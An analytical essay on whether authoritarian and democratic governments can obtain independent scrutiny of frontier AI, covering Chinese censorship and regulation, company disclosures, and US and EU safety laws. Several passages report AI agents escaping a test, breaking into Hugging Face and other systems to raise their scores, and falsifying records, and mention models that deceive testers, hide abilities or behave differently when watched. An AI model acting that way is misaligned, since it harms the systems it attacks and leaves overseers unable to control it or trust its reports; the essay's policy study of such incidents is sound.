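Censors can stop people from organising without suppressing every complaint. In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts collected posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media sites before censors could remove them, then checked which ones disappeared. Censors deleted about 13% of the posts. They were no more likely to delete criticism of the government than praise, but they were much more likely to delete posts about events that might bring people together, whichever side the writer took.

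The rule applied even to matters unrelated to politics. After the Fukushima accident, a false rumour that iodised salt protected against radiation set off panic buying in Zhejiang province, and censors deleted many of the posts about it.

Rulers can therefore read much criticism without letting critics act together. But censors might delete a warning about AI for the same reason they deleted the salt rumour. They would probably leave up a post about a chatbot's mistakes but remove one that persuaded thousands of people to gather outside a data centre. Jacob Coxon's widely read warnings would have been an obvious target for censorship.

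Earlier models explained why a ruler might let journalists expose bad officials. In *China's Strategic Censorship* (2014), Peter Lorentzen models a ruler who also adjusts how much journalists can report, allowing some stories about local corruption and blocking others. Readers do not know how many stories the censors have blocked, so they cannot tell whether a month with few corruption stories reflects honest government or strict censorship. When people are already angry, even a few extra stories might start a revolt, so the ruler allows fewer.

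He therefore learns least from the press when discontent is greatest. If AI put millions of people out of work, he would have a stronger reason to suppress reports of AI failures, just when companies and ministries were coming to depend on AI. Both studies also describe a more permissive period than the present. King and colleagues collected their posts in 2011, and Xi Jinping's government has since restricted journalists much more tightly.

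Rulers have other sources of information besides the press. In his history *Dictatorship and Information* (2023), Martin Dimitrov describes how communist governments in Europe and China monitored their citizens. Secret police recruited informers, party branches reported on the public mood, and journalists wrote confidential articles that only officials could read. Citizens also wrote to the authorities about problems such as poor housing and shortages.

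Dimitrov considers these letters especially valuable because people wrote them voluntarily, and often before they were angry enough to oppose the government. But people write only if they expect an answer. In Bulgaria, complaints fell during the 1980s as citizens lost confidence that the authorities would respond. This left the party more dependent on the police, who mostly detected discontent after it had become opposition. Even good information did not save these governments, because many of their leaders knew by 1989 how unpopular they were but could not repair the economies that had caused the discontent.

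### Could these channels work for AI?

There is a reasonable case that a government can get safety information without political freedom. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that researchers who study domestic safety regulation are fairly optimistic about adapting methods from nuclear power and other dangerous industries to AI. AI should be easier to supervise than air pollution in one respect, because China has thousands of polluting factories, while any country has at most a handful of frontier AI developers. A government could station inspectors permanently at each developer.

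It could also give them access that independent auditors have to negotiate. OpenAI did not let METR run the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, or investigate the company's earlier decisions. A government could order a developer to allow both, and punish anyone who hid records.

A ruler has a personal interest in finding out whether he could lose control of an AI system. He can breathe filtered air while his subjects breathe smog, but an AI that deceived its operators and took over military networks would threaten him too. He might therefore value honest reports on this danger more than honest pollution readings.

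Each of the four substitutes would still need considerable changes:

| Substitute | How it might work for AI | What would make it harder than before |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential peer review | Engineers from several developers inspect one another's safety tests and grade them in private | Developers compete, and an inspector could take valuable secrets home |
| Automatic measurement | Hardware sends records of computing power and training runs straight to a regulator | Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, and a model may behave differently when it is being watched |
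| Rewards for insiders | The state pays engineers who report a cancelled test or a secret training run | Officials may struggle to confirm a danger that has not yet caused harm |
| Foreign inspection | Government institutes in different countries test models together | Each country may fear revealing its strengths to a rival |

Competition is a serious obstacle to peer review. The National Commission warned that oil companies might resist an organisation like INPO because their technology varies more than nuclear plants' does, and inspections could reveal it to competitors. AI developers have similar worries. Trout argues that they still share an interest in preventing an "AI Three Mile Island", which could ruin careful companies along with careless ones. Trout suggests that requiring developers to insure through a mutual they own could make them fund safety research jointly. An autocrat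 could adopt this scheme without giving his opponents any new freedom.

Foreign inspection has begun in a limited form. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes an agreement between the British and American AI institutes to share information, exchange staff and test a model together. According to the paper, companies are likely to welcome such cooperation because they would not have to repeat the same tests for every government. But Britain and the United States are allies, and a Chinese or Russian ruler would take a much greater risk by letting either country's experts examine his best model. The race models also suggest that revealing a small lead could make both sides less careful.

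The main weakness of all these channels is that they only tell a ruler about his subordinates. Beijing installed monitors to catch misconduct by city governments, and it pays informers to expose mine owners and local officials. Neither helps anyone challenge a decision made in Beijing. Suppose a ruler orders his army to deploy an AI system in six months, but the engineers need two years to make it safe. They can report the problem through every official channel, but the reports will end up with the ruler who set the deadline, or with advisers who know he does not want to change it. As frontier AI takes on a larger role in a country's military and economic plans, more of its dangers will come from decisions at the top.

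Officials can also soften bad news before it reaches the ruler. With an inspector in each company, reports pass through fewer officials, but the inspector still works for a ministry, which may have promised the ruler that the country will overtake its rivals. Having few developers could make this worse. A mayor can close one of 50 cement works without much trouble, but a ministry would find it hard to stop work at the country's only leading AI company. The company could also influence its inspectors with contracts or well-paid jobs, as Chinese cities influenced the firms that ran their air monitors.

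A ruler can make faults harder to hide by creating rival channels of information, with the secret police checking the ministry and a panel of scientists checking both. But people in all three organisations may still give the answer they think he wants. Developers in a democracy also tell their chief executives what those executives want to hear, but a reporter or an opposition politician has something to gain from contradicting them.

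Finally, if all the channels are secret, nobody outside the government can check whether it acted on a warning. INPO's reports are secret too, but Americans have still been able to check what the NRC does with them. GAO searched the NRC's files and published its findings. The campaign group Public Citizen sued for access to INPO reports that the NRC held, and lost in 1992. It later compared 56 INPO reports and evaluations with the NRC's assessments of the same plants. According to Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*, the group concluded that the NRC had failed to address issues raised in all eight areas that INPO evaluated.

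Public Citizen opposed nuclear power, so it was not impartial, and the NRC could publicly dispute its conclusions. Soviet citizens could not start such an argument about Chernobyl, because only people inside the nuclear industry knew that the designer had promised to restrict how operators used the control rods and had not done so.

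## How much independent scrutiny do Chinese AI developers face?

A Chinese company needs approval from the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), before it can offer a chatbot to the public. The government therefore learns a good deal about what Chinese chatbots say, but it is less clear who checks whether the underlying models could cause a catastrophe.

### The test before release

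The approval system grew out of 2022 rules for recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see next in an app. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* translates the main clause, which covers services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". A company must send the regulator details of its algorithm, including its own risk assessment, within ten working days of launching such a service. The government later applied the same criterion to generative AI.

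Officials thus look hardest at technology that could help people share opinions and act together, which is close to how Bueno de Mesquita and Downs define a coordination good. A model that never leaves the company doesn't help the public do either, so OpenAI's internal research model, which powered most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, would probably not have needed this kind of approval in China.

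A developer has to show how its product avoids 31 categories of risk, from age and gender discrimination to "violating core socialist values", according to Briefly's *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom*. The local CAC office reviews the application and forwards it to the central office for a final decision. According to AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a company that builds an app on an approved model only has to register the app.

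According to guidance from Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance vendor, the company needs at least 2,000 test questions that cover the 31 risks. It also needs 500 prompts that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. The second set discourages developers from building a chatbot that avoids every awkward subject. These requirements concern what a chatbot tells its users, so an agent that breaks into another company's network could still pass.

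The Carnegie Endowment concluded in 2023 that controlling information was a central goal of China's AI rules, though the rules also protect workers whose schedules depend on an algorithm. Companies take the required assessment seriously because the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can keep a product off the market. The assessment is weaker as independent scrutiny, because the developer conducts it and the official who reviews it answers to the government. ChinaTalk's sources also described the procedures as poorly formalised and constantly changing, so outsiders can't easily tell what tests an approved model has passed.

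### State testers and a private one

Other Chinese bodies do test for more serious dangers. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank, invites companies to register for safety evaluations, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports. It has published unflattering results. *AI Safety in China #24*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, reports that CAICT found inadequate safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks in most of the coding models it tested.

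CAICT has been less forthcoming about loss of control. Its benchmark includes power-seeking, a model's tendency to acquire resources or influence that its task does not require. But a 2025 update gave results only for hallucinations, a model's false or invented statements, according to Ding in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. CAICT may have omitted power-seeking for political reasons, or because it thought its tests were too immature to publish. Its own safety report ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because CAICT considered the danger unlikely in the near term.

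The Shanghai AI Laboratory is a state-backed institute that studies frontier risks and also trains its own models. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the laboratory's director chairs the AI safety group of TC260, China's main cybersecurity standards committee, and that the group's vice-chairs come from state security and police institutes. The laboratory doesn't depend on DeepSeek or Alibaba and can examine both, but it can't independently examine its own models. It would also find it hard to contradict the ministries whose staff help run the committee.

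Concordia AI, whose *AI Safety in China* page describes its testing, has more distance from the state. It runs a public monitor of frontier AI risks, which it calls an effort to evaluate safety independently. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In July it launched a new version of the monitor at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which President Xi Jinping attended. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

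A private organisation published bad news about AI at one of the Chinese government's showcase events, which counts against the claim that scrutiny needs political freedom. But testing a finished model is the easiest part of an audit, and there is no public Chinese counterpart to METR's investigation of OpenAI's logs.

### Commitments, frameworks and drafts

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), signed voluntary safety commitments. They promised to test their models for serious dangers, set up safety teams and be more open about what the models can do. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) quotes Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, who saw in this "a surprising consensus" between Chinese and American developers. As with the Western promises, nobody outside the companies can enforce these. In a later round, 13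 companies made commitments about the safety of AI agents.

Government documents have become much more explicit about catastrophic risks. TC260 published its second AI safety framework in September 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reads it as evidence of growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. A third version followed on 14 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 wrote it under the CAC's guidance with state institutes, research bodies and companies.

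The risks listed in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) include models that deceive their testers, hide their abilities or refuse their users' instructions. The framework also notes that developers of closed models design their safeguards alone, by rules that outsiders can hardly check. Its opening principles give "social supervision" a role alongside government regulation and industry self-discipline, but make AI innovation the first priority.

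One passage in the framework describes models that escaped from a test and broke into real systems to improve their scores. It cites industry reports without naming a company, but the description closely matches OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack. Chinese officials could read about that attack because Hugging Face, OpenAI and METR had published their findings. A government that restricts its own press can still learn from other countries' disclosures. But those disclosures are mostly about other countries' models, which may not have the same faults as Chinese ones.

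None of these frameworks has the force of law. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* observes that the CAC has avoided new binding rules since it regulated generative AI, and uses TC260's annual updates to keep its influence. The legislature has not passed a general AI law, though scholars published a draft AI Basic Law in April 2026, the third such expert draft, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* reports that Zhang Linghan, lead author of an earlier draft, argues that China is not stalling and that AI requires changes to many laws, such as the one on road traffic, more than it requires a single new law.

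Accident reporting is another gap. In 2025, China issued a guideline on responding to AI incidents, but it does not address frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. It includes little about whom an engineer should tell if AI agents escape from a test.

### Insiders

Chinese law protects miners who report dangerous shafts, but it has no protection designed for AI staff. The closest thing is a section on whistleblowers added in 2025 to an expert draft of an AI law, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*. Scholars wrote the draft, so it has no legal force.

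The Future of Life Institute found no published whistleblower policy at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek. That alone is weak evidence of political restriction, because only two of the nine companies in its index, Anthropic and OpenAI, had published one. Some of its reviewers found "not much to evaluate" at Z.ai and DeepSeek, while others noted in the companies' favour that there were no reports of retaliation. A lack of reports is weaker evidence of good treatment in China than in France, where Mistral is based, because a French engineer fired for giving a warning could take the story to a newspaper.

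Pressure from the state may be growing. In July 2026, Chinese officials discussed making the theft or leak of proprietary model technology an offence under the National Security Law, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026). The officials were worried about trade secrets and foreign rivals, but such a rule could also deter engineers from raising safety concerns. A warning about a model is hard to make credible without technical details, and an engineer would have to guess whether a prosecutor would see those details as evidence or as stolen technology. OpenAI's dismissals left its staff similarly unsure what they could send to METR, but OpenAI could at most dismiss them or take them to court, while an engineer in China could face criminal prosecution under the proposed rule.

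The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that the Chinese authorities had also told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. The motive again seems to be technological rivalry. Even so, researchers who can't easily leave the country have lost their last resort if they anger a powerful employer.

### What the companies disclose

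Chinese developers publish a great deal about how their models work and much less about how dangerous they might be.

| Company | What it has disclosed | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Weights and code of its Kimi K3 model; how it collected training data; hacking scores for Kimi K3.1 Pro | The training data |
| Alibaba | Its methods of alignment and adversarial testing; some results on misaligned behaviour | A full safety framework; a whistleblower policy |
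| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey | A full safety framework; a whistleblower policy |
| DeepSeek | How it discourages agents from cheating on their tasks | A full safety framework; a whistleblower policy; answers to the survey |

The Future of Life Institute's expert panel gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D− overall and DeepSeek an F in July 2026. It did not grade Moonshot. Comparing the three with the two Western companies that also failed helps to separate the effects of politics from other causes:

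| Area | Alibaba Cloud | Z.ai | DeepSeek | Mistral (France) | xAI (US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | F | D− |
| Current harms | C− | C− | D− | F | F |
| Safety frameworks | D− | D− | F | F | D |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | D− | F | F | F | F |

The French company Mistral did no better than any of the three Chinese companies in any of these areas, which suggests that dictatorship isn't the main reason for their low grades. DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI were all founded in 2023, and young companies racing to catch up may give safety reports low priority. A small budget could also explain part of DeepSeek's grade, but it can't explain why Alibaba, one of China's richest companies, has no published framework. Chinese companies may also have started safety work later. Concordia AI reported in October 2026 that ByteDance,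 the owner of TikTok, had only recently set up a new safety department.

The index may also underrate Chinese companies. Three of its ten indicators for information sharing check whether a company takes part in a G7 reporting scheme, has signed the European Union's code of practice and has answered the institute's own survey. A company that sells mainly in China has little reason to do any of these. To reduce such bias, the institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation, and one of the seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, works in Beijing. The institute also concedes that it can't always distinguish a company that does little about safety from one that publishes little about it.

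A deeper disagreement is about who should be responsible for safety. Reviewers described the three Chinese companies' deference to government guidance as "complete passivity" about the most extreme risks. A Chinese executive could answer that responsible companies follow the regulator, and that American companies write their own frameworks because nobody has written one for them. But the filing rules are mostly about speech and TC260's frameworks are voluntary, so a company that waits for instructions will have received few about catastrophic risks.

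### Moonshot's hacking scores

Moonshot made the most detailed Chinese disclosure about a dangerous ability on 24 October 2026, when it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company had removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33%.

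The filtering therefore cancelled about a sixth of the improvement, and the model Moonshot released was still far better at hacking than the one it replaced. Readers know this only because Moonshot also published the older model's score, which a company seeking only praise could have left out.

Even with the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, outsiders could check only part of the claim. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called the account unusually frank for a product launch, but noted that nobody outside the company could verify the figures until it released the weights, which it promised to do by 4 November. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power could test the model and see how cheaply a hacker could retrain it to recover the lost ability. But only Moonshot has the version that scored 90.5%, so outsiders would still have to take the company's word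 for the size of the reduction.

It is unclear what persuaded Moonshot to limit its new model's hacking ability. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) describes the decision as coming amid growing fear of AI-assisted hacking. TC260 had warned about the spread of hacking ability less than six weeks before the decision. In July, British and American government testers had found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. If foreign testers caused the change, they did so without help from a free press in China.

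### Open weights

Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai release the weights of many of their models, so foreigners can test them without permission from the company or Beijing and publish what they find. In a July study, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation gave Moonshot's Kimi K3 an overall hacking score of 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). In 41 tasks involving flaws in a component of the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice, while the best comparison models succeeded in about 20. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the agencies could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted. Moonshot has since published the weights, which removes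 that obstacle.

Outsiders can learn little from a model's weights about how a company made it or what the company does with models it has not released. Michael Kratsios, an American official, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* finds the test results consistent with the accusation, but the evidence that could settle it is in Moonshot's training data. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* notes that Moonshot published its method of collecting that data but not the data itself. A foreign tester also could not learn from the weights whether Kimi agents had ever escaped from a test inside the company, or whether an engineer had objected to the release.

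The same openness creates a danger, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. The British institute warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", and estimated that open models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones. TC260's new framework also warns that users can strip an open model's safeguards and that the developer can't repair every copy. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Chinese developers reply that security teams can inspect and adapt open models for defence.

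This route to scrutiny exists because it suits Chinese companies and the government, and either could close it. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) points out that Xi used a July speech to call for both more open source and AI that stays secure and controllable. Webster thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two. China introduced export controls on AI in the autumn, but Concordia AI judged that they were "not the end of open weight". If a later rule did end open-weight releases, foreign testers would have to negotiate for access, as they do with American companies, and would have less to offer in return.

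### Scientists who warn

Chinese scientists can speak openly about AI catastrophe, and some of the most prominent do. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, joined Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton in writing a 2024 *Science* article on managing extreme AI risks. Yi Zeng directs a safety institute in Beijing and sat on the panel that gave DeepSeek a failing grade. At the 2025 World AI Conference, the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. A scholar at Tongji University has argued that the state should treat existential risk from AI as a national security issue.

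Government agencies also warn the public about AI. In March 2026, the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" about OpenClaw, an AI agent with a lobster for a mascot. The manual got more than a million views on the social network RedNote. Along with technical risks, it warned that the agent could spread misinformation, one of the Communist Party's oldest concerns.

These warnings are about the technology, its users or particular companies, and they agree with Xi's call for greater awareness of risk. None of them challenges a decision by the party's leaders, such as how fast to put AI into government or how the police should use it. China Media Project argues that the party's political goals seriously constrain Chinese scientists and companies, and that parts of the official idea of AI safety would count as unsafe in a freer society. The CAC, for example, considers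 it safe for a chatbot to refuse to discuss the Tiananmen massacre. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) also describes extensive political and ideological controls on generative AI.

Nobody has published an exact list of what Chinese AI scientists may not say, and the limits probably depend on the audience as much as the subject. Jiang Yanyong was treated as a hero for exposing the scale of SARS but was detained after he wrote about Tiananmen. Censors also tend to tolerate complaints until people start to organise around them. A professor who tells a conference that AI could escape human control is in little danger, but asking 100 million people to demand a halt, as Jacob Coxon's posts came close to doing, would count as organising.

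Chinese experts do have private access to policymakers. The Politburo held a meeting on AI development and safety in 2025, its first on the subject since 2018, and scientists such as Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, help write the national standards. Outsiders can't easily judge how much these experts influence policy, though Geopolitechs finds that academic debate has had limited influence. American lawmakers also did little after Coxon's warning, but his supporters could see how many bills failed and who had blocked them.

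## How much scrutiny do democracies require of AI developers?

Anyone in the United States or Europe may criticise an AI company, but that freedom does not include a right to inspect it. METR could investigate the attack on Hugging Face only because OpenAI allowed it to. Step 5 of the argument assumes that democracies use their freedoms to obtain scrutiny, but the US government has so far settled for a promise on audits.

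### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control in the two-page accord. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and make sure they do not hack into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should also assess whether the controls work. An independent committee of the board should receive all these reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

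An auditor under the accord has a narrower task than METR, which asked what OpenAI's agents had done and why. The auditor has to judge only whether a company's own controls work, so a company could pass even if its controls covered too little.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance, according to a White House statement quoted by Reuters in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets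 deadline for external auditor*.

The December deadline is for hiring an auditor, and there is no deadline for finishing an audit. The White House wants controls that monitor models "around critical areas", but its statement does not define those areas in any detail. The four commitments also do not require companies to publish their auditors' findings.

The accord has no penalties either. In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Trump called it "morally binding" and that the companies were already doing some of what they promised, or had promised it before. A company without an auditor on 1 January will risk only embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure, which can matter to a business that wants government contracts.

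In *The giant loophole in the White House AI deal*, Desai (2026) objects that the accord does not settle who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help a developer design its safety controls and then take a fee for declaring that they work. Desai is chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited assessments of AI systems and would probably gain customers if accreditation became the norm. The objection is still sound, because audits in Gujarat failed when the plants chose and paid their own auditors.

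Criticism also comes from people who do not sell audits. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that it was unwise to trust self-policing so much after the summer's hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the danger.

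### What the law requires

Three American states have gone further than the federal government. California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act all require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. DLA Piper (2026) finds the three laws very similar, except that Illinois also requires audits. New York's law was quite different when the governor signed it in December 2025, but the state amended it in March 2026 to bring it into line with California's, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*.

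The European Union's AI Act places general duties on developers of the most powerful models. A code of practice explains in more detail how to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but companies that don't sign must still show that they comply with the Act.

| Law | Duty to publish | Incident reports | Outside evaluation | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Not required, but the developer must disclose how far it used outside evaluators | Up to $1 million per violation |
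| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as California | Within 72 hours | Not required | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois's Safety Measures Act (from January 2027, with some duties from 2028) | Much the same as California | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | A yearly independent audit from 2028, for developers with revenue above $500 million | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
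| EU AI Act and code of practice (duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026) | A summary of training data; under the code, a summary of the safety framework where the public needs it | Without undue delay; under the code, within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Under the code, independent evaluators test the riskier models, with exceptions; the EU's AI Office can also test models | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

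In early December 2026, only the Californian and European rules were in force. Illinois will start requiring incident reports and protecting whistleblowers on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that developers won't need a framework or an audit until a year later. The law firm also expects the three states to set a national standard in practice, because the leading developers operate in all of them.

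There is a respectable case for starting with disclosure. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that AI changes faster than legislators can write detailed rules, so it makes sense to have companies publish their own safety commitments and hold them to those. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes a similar dilemma, in which legislators risk locking in the wrong rules if they act early and acting too late if they wait. SB 53 produces evidence in the meantime. Singer and colleagues add that California still has to strengthen its capacity for outside evaluation and make sure it hears enough about serious incidents.

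Illinois's audit will verify more, but it has the same weakness as the White House accord. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that auditors will check whether companies comply with their own standards. A developer could therefore make its audit easier by promising less. But Illinois also makes developers publish their frameworks, so critics will at least be able to see how little a company has promised, which may not be possible under the accord.

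### Would the law have required a report on Hugging Face?

What a developer must report depends on how the law defines an incident. SB 53 lists four kinds, three of which involve actual harm: someone gains access to a model's weights and causes death or injury, a developer loses control of a model with the same result, or a catastrophic risk comes true. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, as far as anyone knows, and fell far short of California's threshold for a catastrophe.

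The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The agents' falsified records might qualify, but the law excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it, and counts other deception only if it demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI designed its test to provoke hacking, not deception, so a regulator could argue that the exclusion does not apply. OpenAI could answer that trial entries in a log did not make a catastrophe more likely. The main American law on AI safety may therefore not cover an incident that prompted a national debate on the subject.

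The European duty has a similar problem. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* shows that it depends on the definition of a "serious incident", which the Act ties to results such as death, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI suggests that uncertainty about the law may partly explain this, and recommends reading the definition more broadly.

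The maximum fines also differ greatly. Suppose a developer with yearly revenue of $20 billion breaks its own safety framework. Illinois's highest fine for a repeat violation, $3 million, equals about 80 minutes of the company's revenue. The EU's maximum, 3% of yearly revenue, would be $600 million, or about 11 days' revenue. A state could fine a company for several violations at once, and a public case would hurt its reputation, but a $3 million fine would hardly influence a decision to release a model on time.

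### Could Washington override the states?

The Trump administration wants a single national AI policy. UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* summarises the president's executive order, in which he argues that 50 sets of state rules would burden companies, especially start-ups. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs help from Congress or the courts. In 2026 the White House proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws, but Congress had not enacted it as of July, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

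A more balanced federal bill might still weaken scrutiny. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would create federal requirements for frontier developers (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety proposed so far, but he considers it harmful on balance as written because it would override so many state laws.

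OpenAI has also proposed a federal framework. Its blueprint of 2 June includes what it calls "reverse federalism", in which Congress would turn recent and pending state laws into national ones (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Whether this would increase scrutiny depends on which states' rules Congress copied. A national law based on Illinois's would require audits of every large developer, but one based on California's would not.

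The state laws remain in force for now, and the elections of November 2026 made Congress less likely to cancel them, since Democrats will control both chambers from January. But Democrats may struggle to pass stronger rules. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that any bill must survive the veto of a president who favours light regulation. The Cato Institute, which published the article, also favours light regulation.

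### Why democracies ask for so little

Legislators have allowed developers some secrecy, for good reasons. SB 53 lets a developer remove trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, as long as it describes and justifies the cuts and keeps the full text for five years. California also exempts incident reports from its public records law, so journalists cannot demand them. The state is to publish an anonymised summary each year instead. These rules protect companies from thieves and competitors, but they mean that most Californians will learn about an incident only if the company or a leaker tells them.

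Companies have also worked to weaken the laws. In 2024 California's legislature passed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53 ended what The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* calls a years-long lobbying battle, and its final version does not require an audit. New York's legislature first approved fines of up to $10 million, and $30 million for repeat violations, but the state later cut both limits by 90%. Lobbying may not explain every concession. Newsom said he vetoed SB 1047 because it singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not people used them in risky ways.

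Several AI companies have formed political funds called super PACs to help elect candidates who could block or reshape AI bills, according to Built In's *State AI Regulations*. Voters can frustrate such efforts. After the midterms, the newsletter Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and that groups favouring safety rules had done well.

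Competition with China gives politicians another reason to hold back from requiring scrutiny. On the day he signed the accord, Trump said there would be a winner and a loser in AI, with no second place. He also promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology, and said that America was "leading by a lot". These statements are in tension, because in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team that knows it is far ahead can take every precaution and still win. If Trump is right about the lead, the United States has time to wait for its auditors. If the lead is only a few months, his worry about losing is more reasonable, but so is the fear that both sides will take too many risks.

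Treating AI as a matter of national security moves scrutiny out of public view. An order Trump signed in June 2026 created a 30-day window in which security agencies could examine powerful models before release. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), companies may decline the review and the government cannot block a launch. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the AI task force, and a senior defence official, Emil Michael, is to build its system for reporting incidents. Such officials can read classified evidence that METR could never see, but they are used to keeping what they learn secret, and a reporting system like this would look much the same in an autocracy.

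Evaluators who work in public have less power because they depend on companies for access, as METR did, and on employees who may tell them less after OpenAI's dismissals. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets out conditions for their independence. It calls on companies to give evaluators the same access as their own senior risk staff, let them publish after a short, limited redaction process, and never make payment depend on the findings. It also calls for protection from retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that would continue after an unwelcome report.

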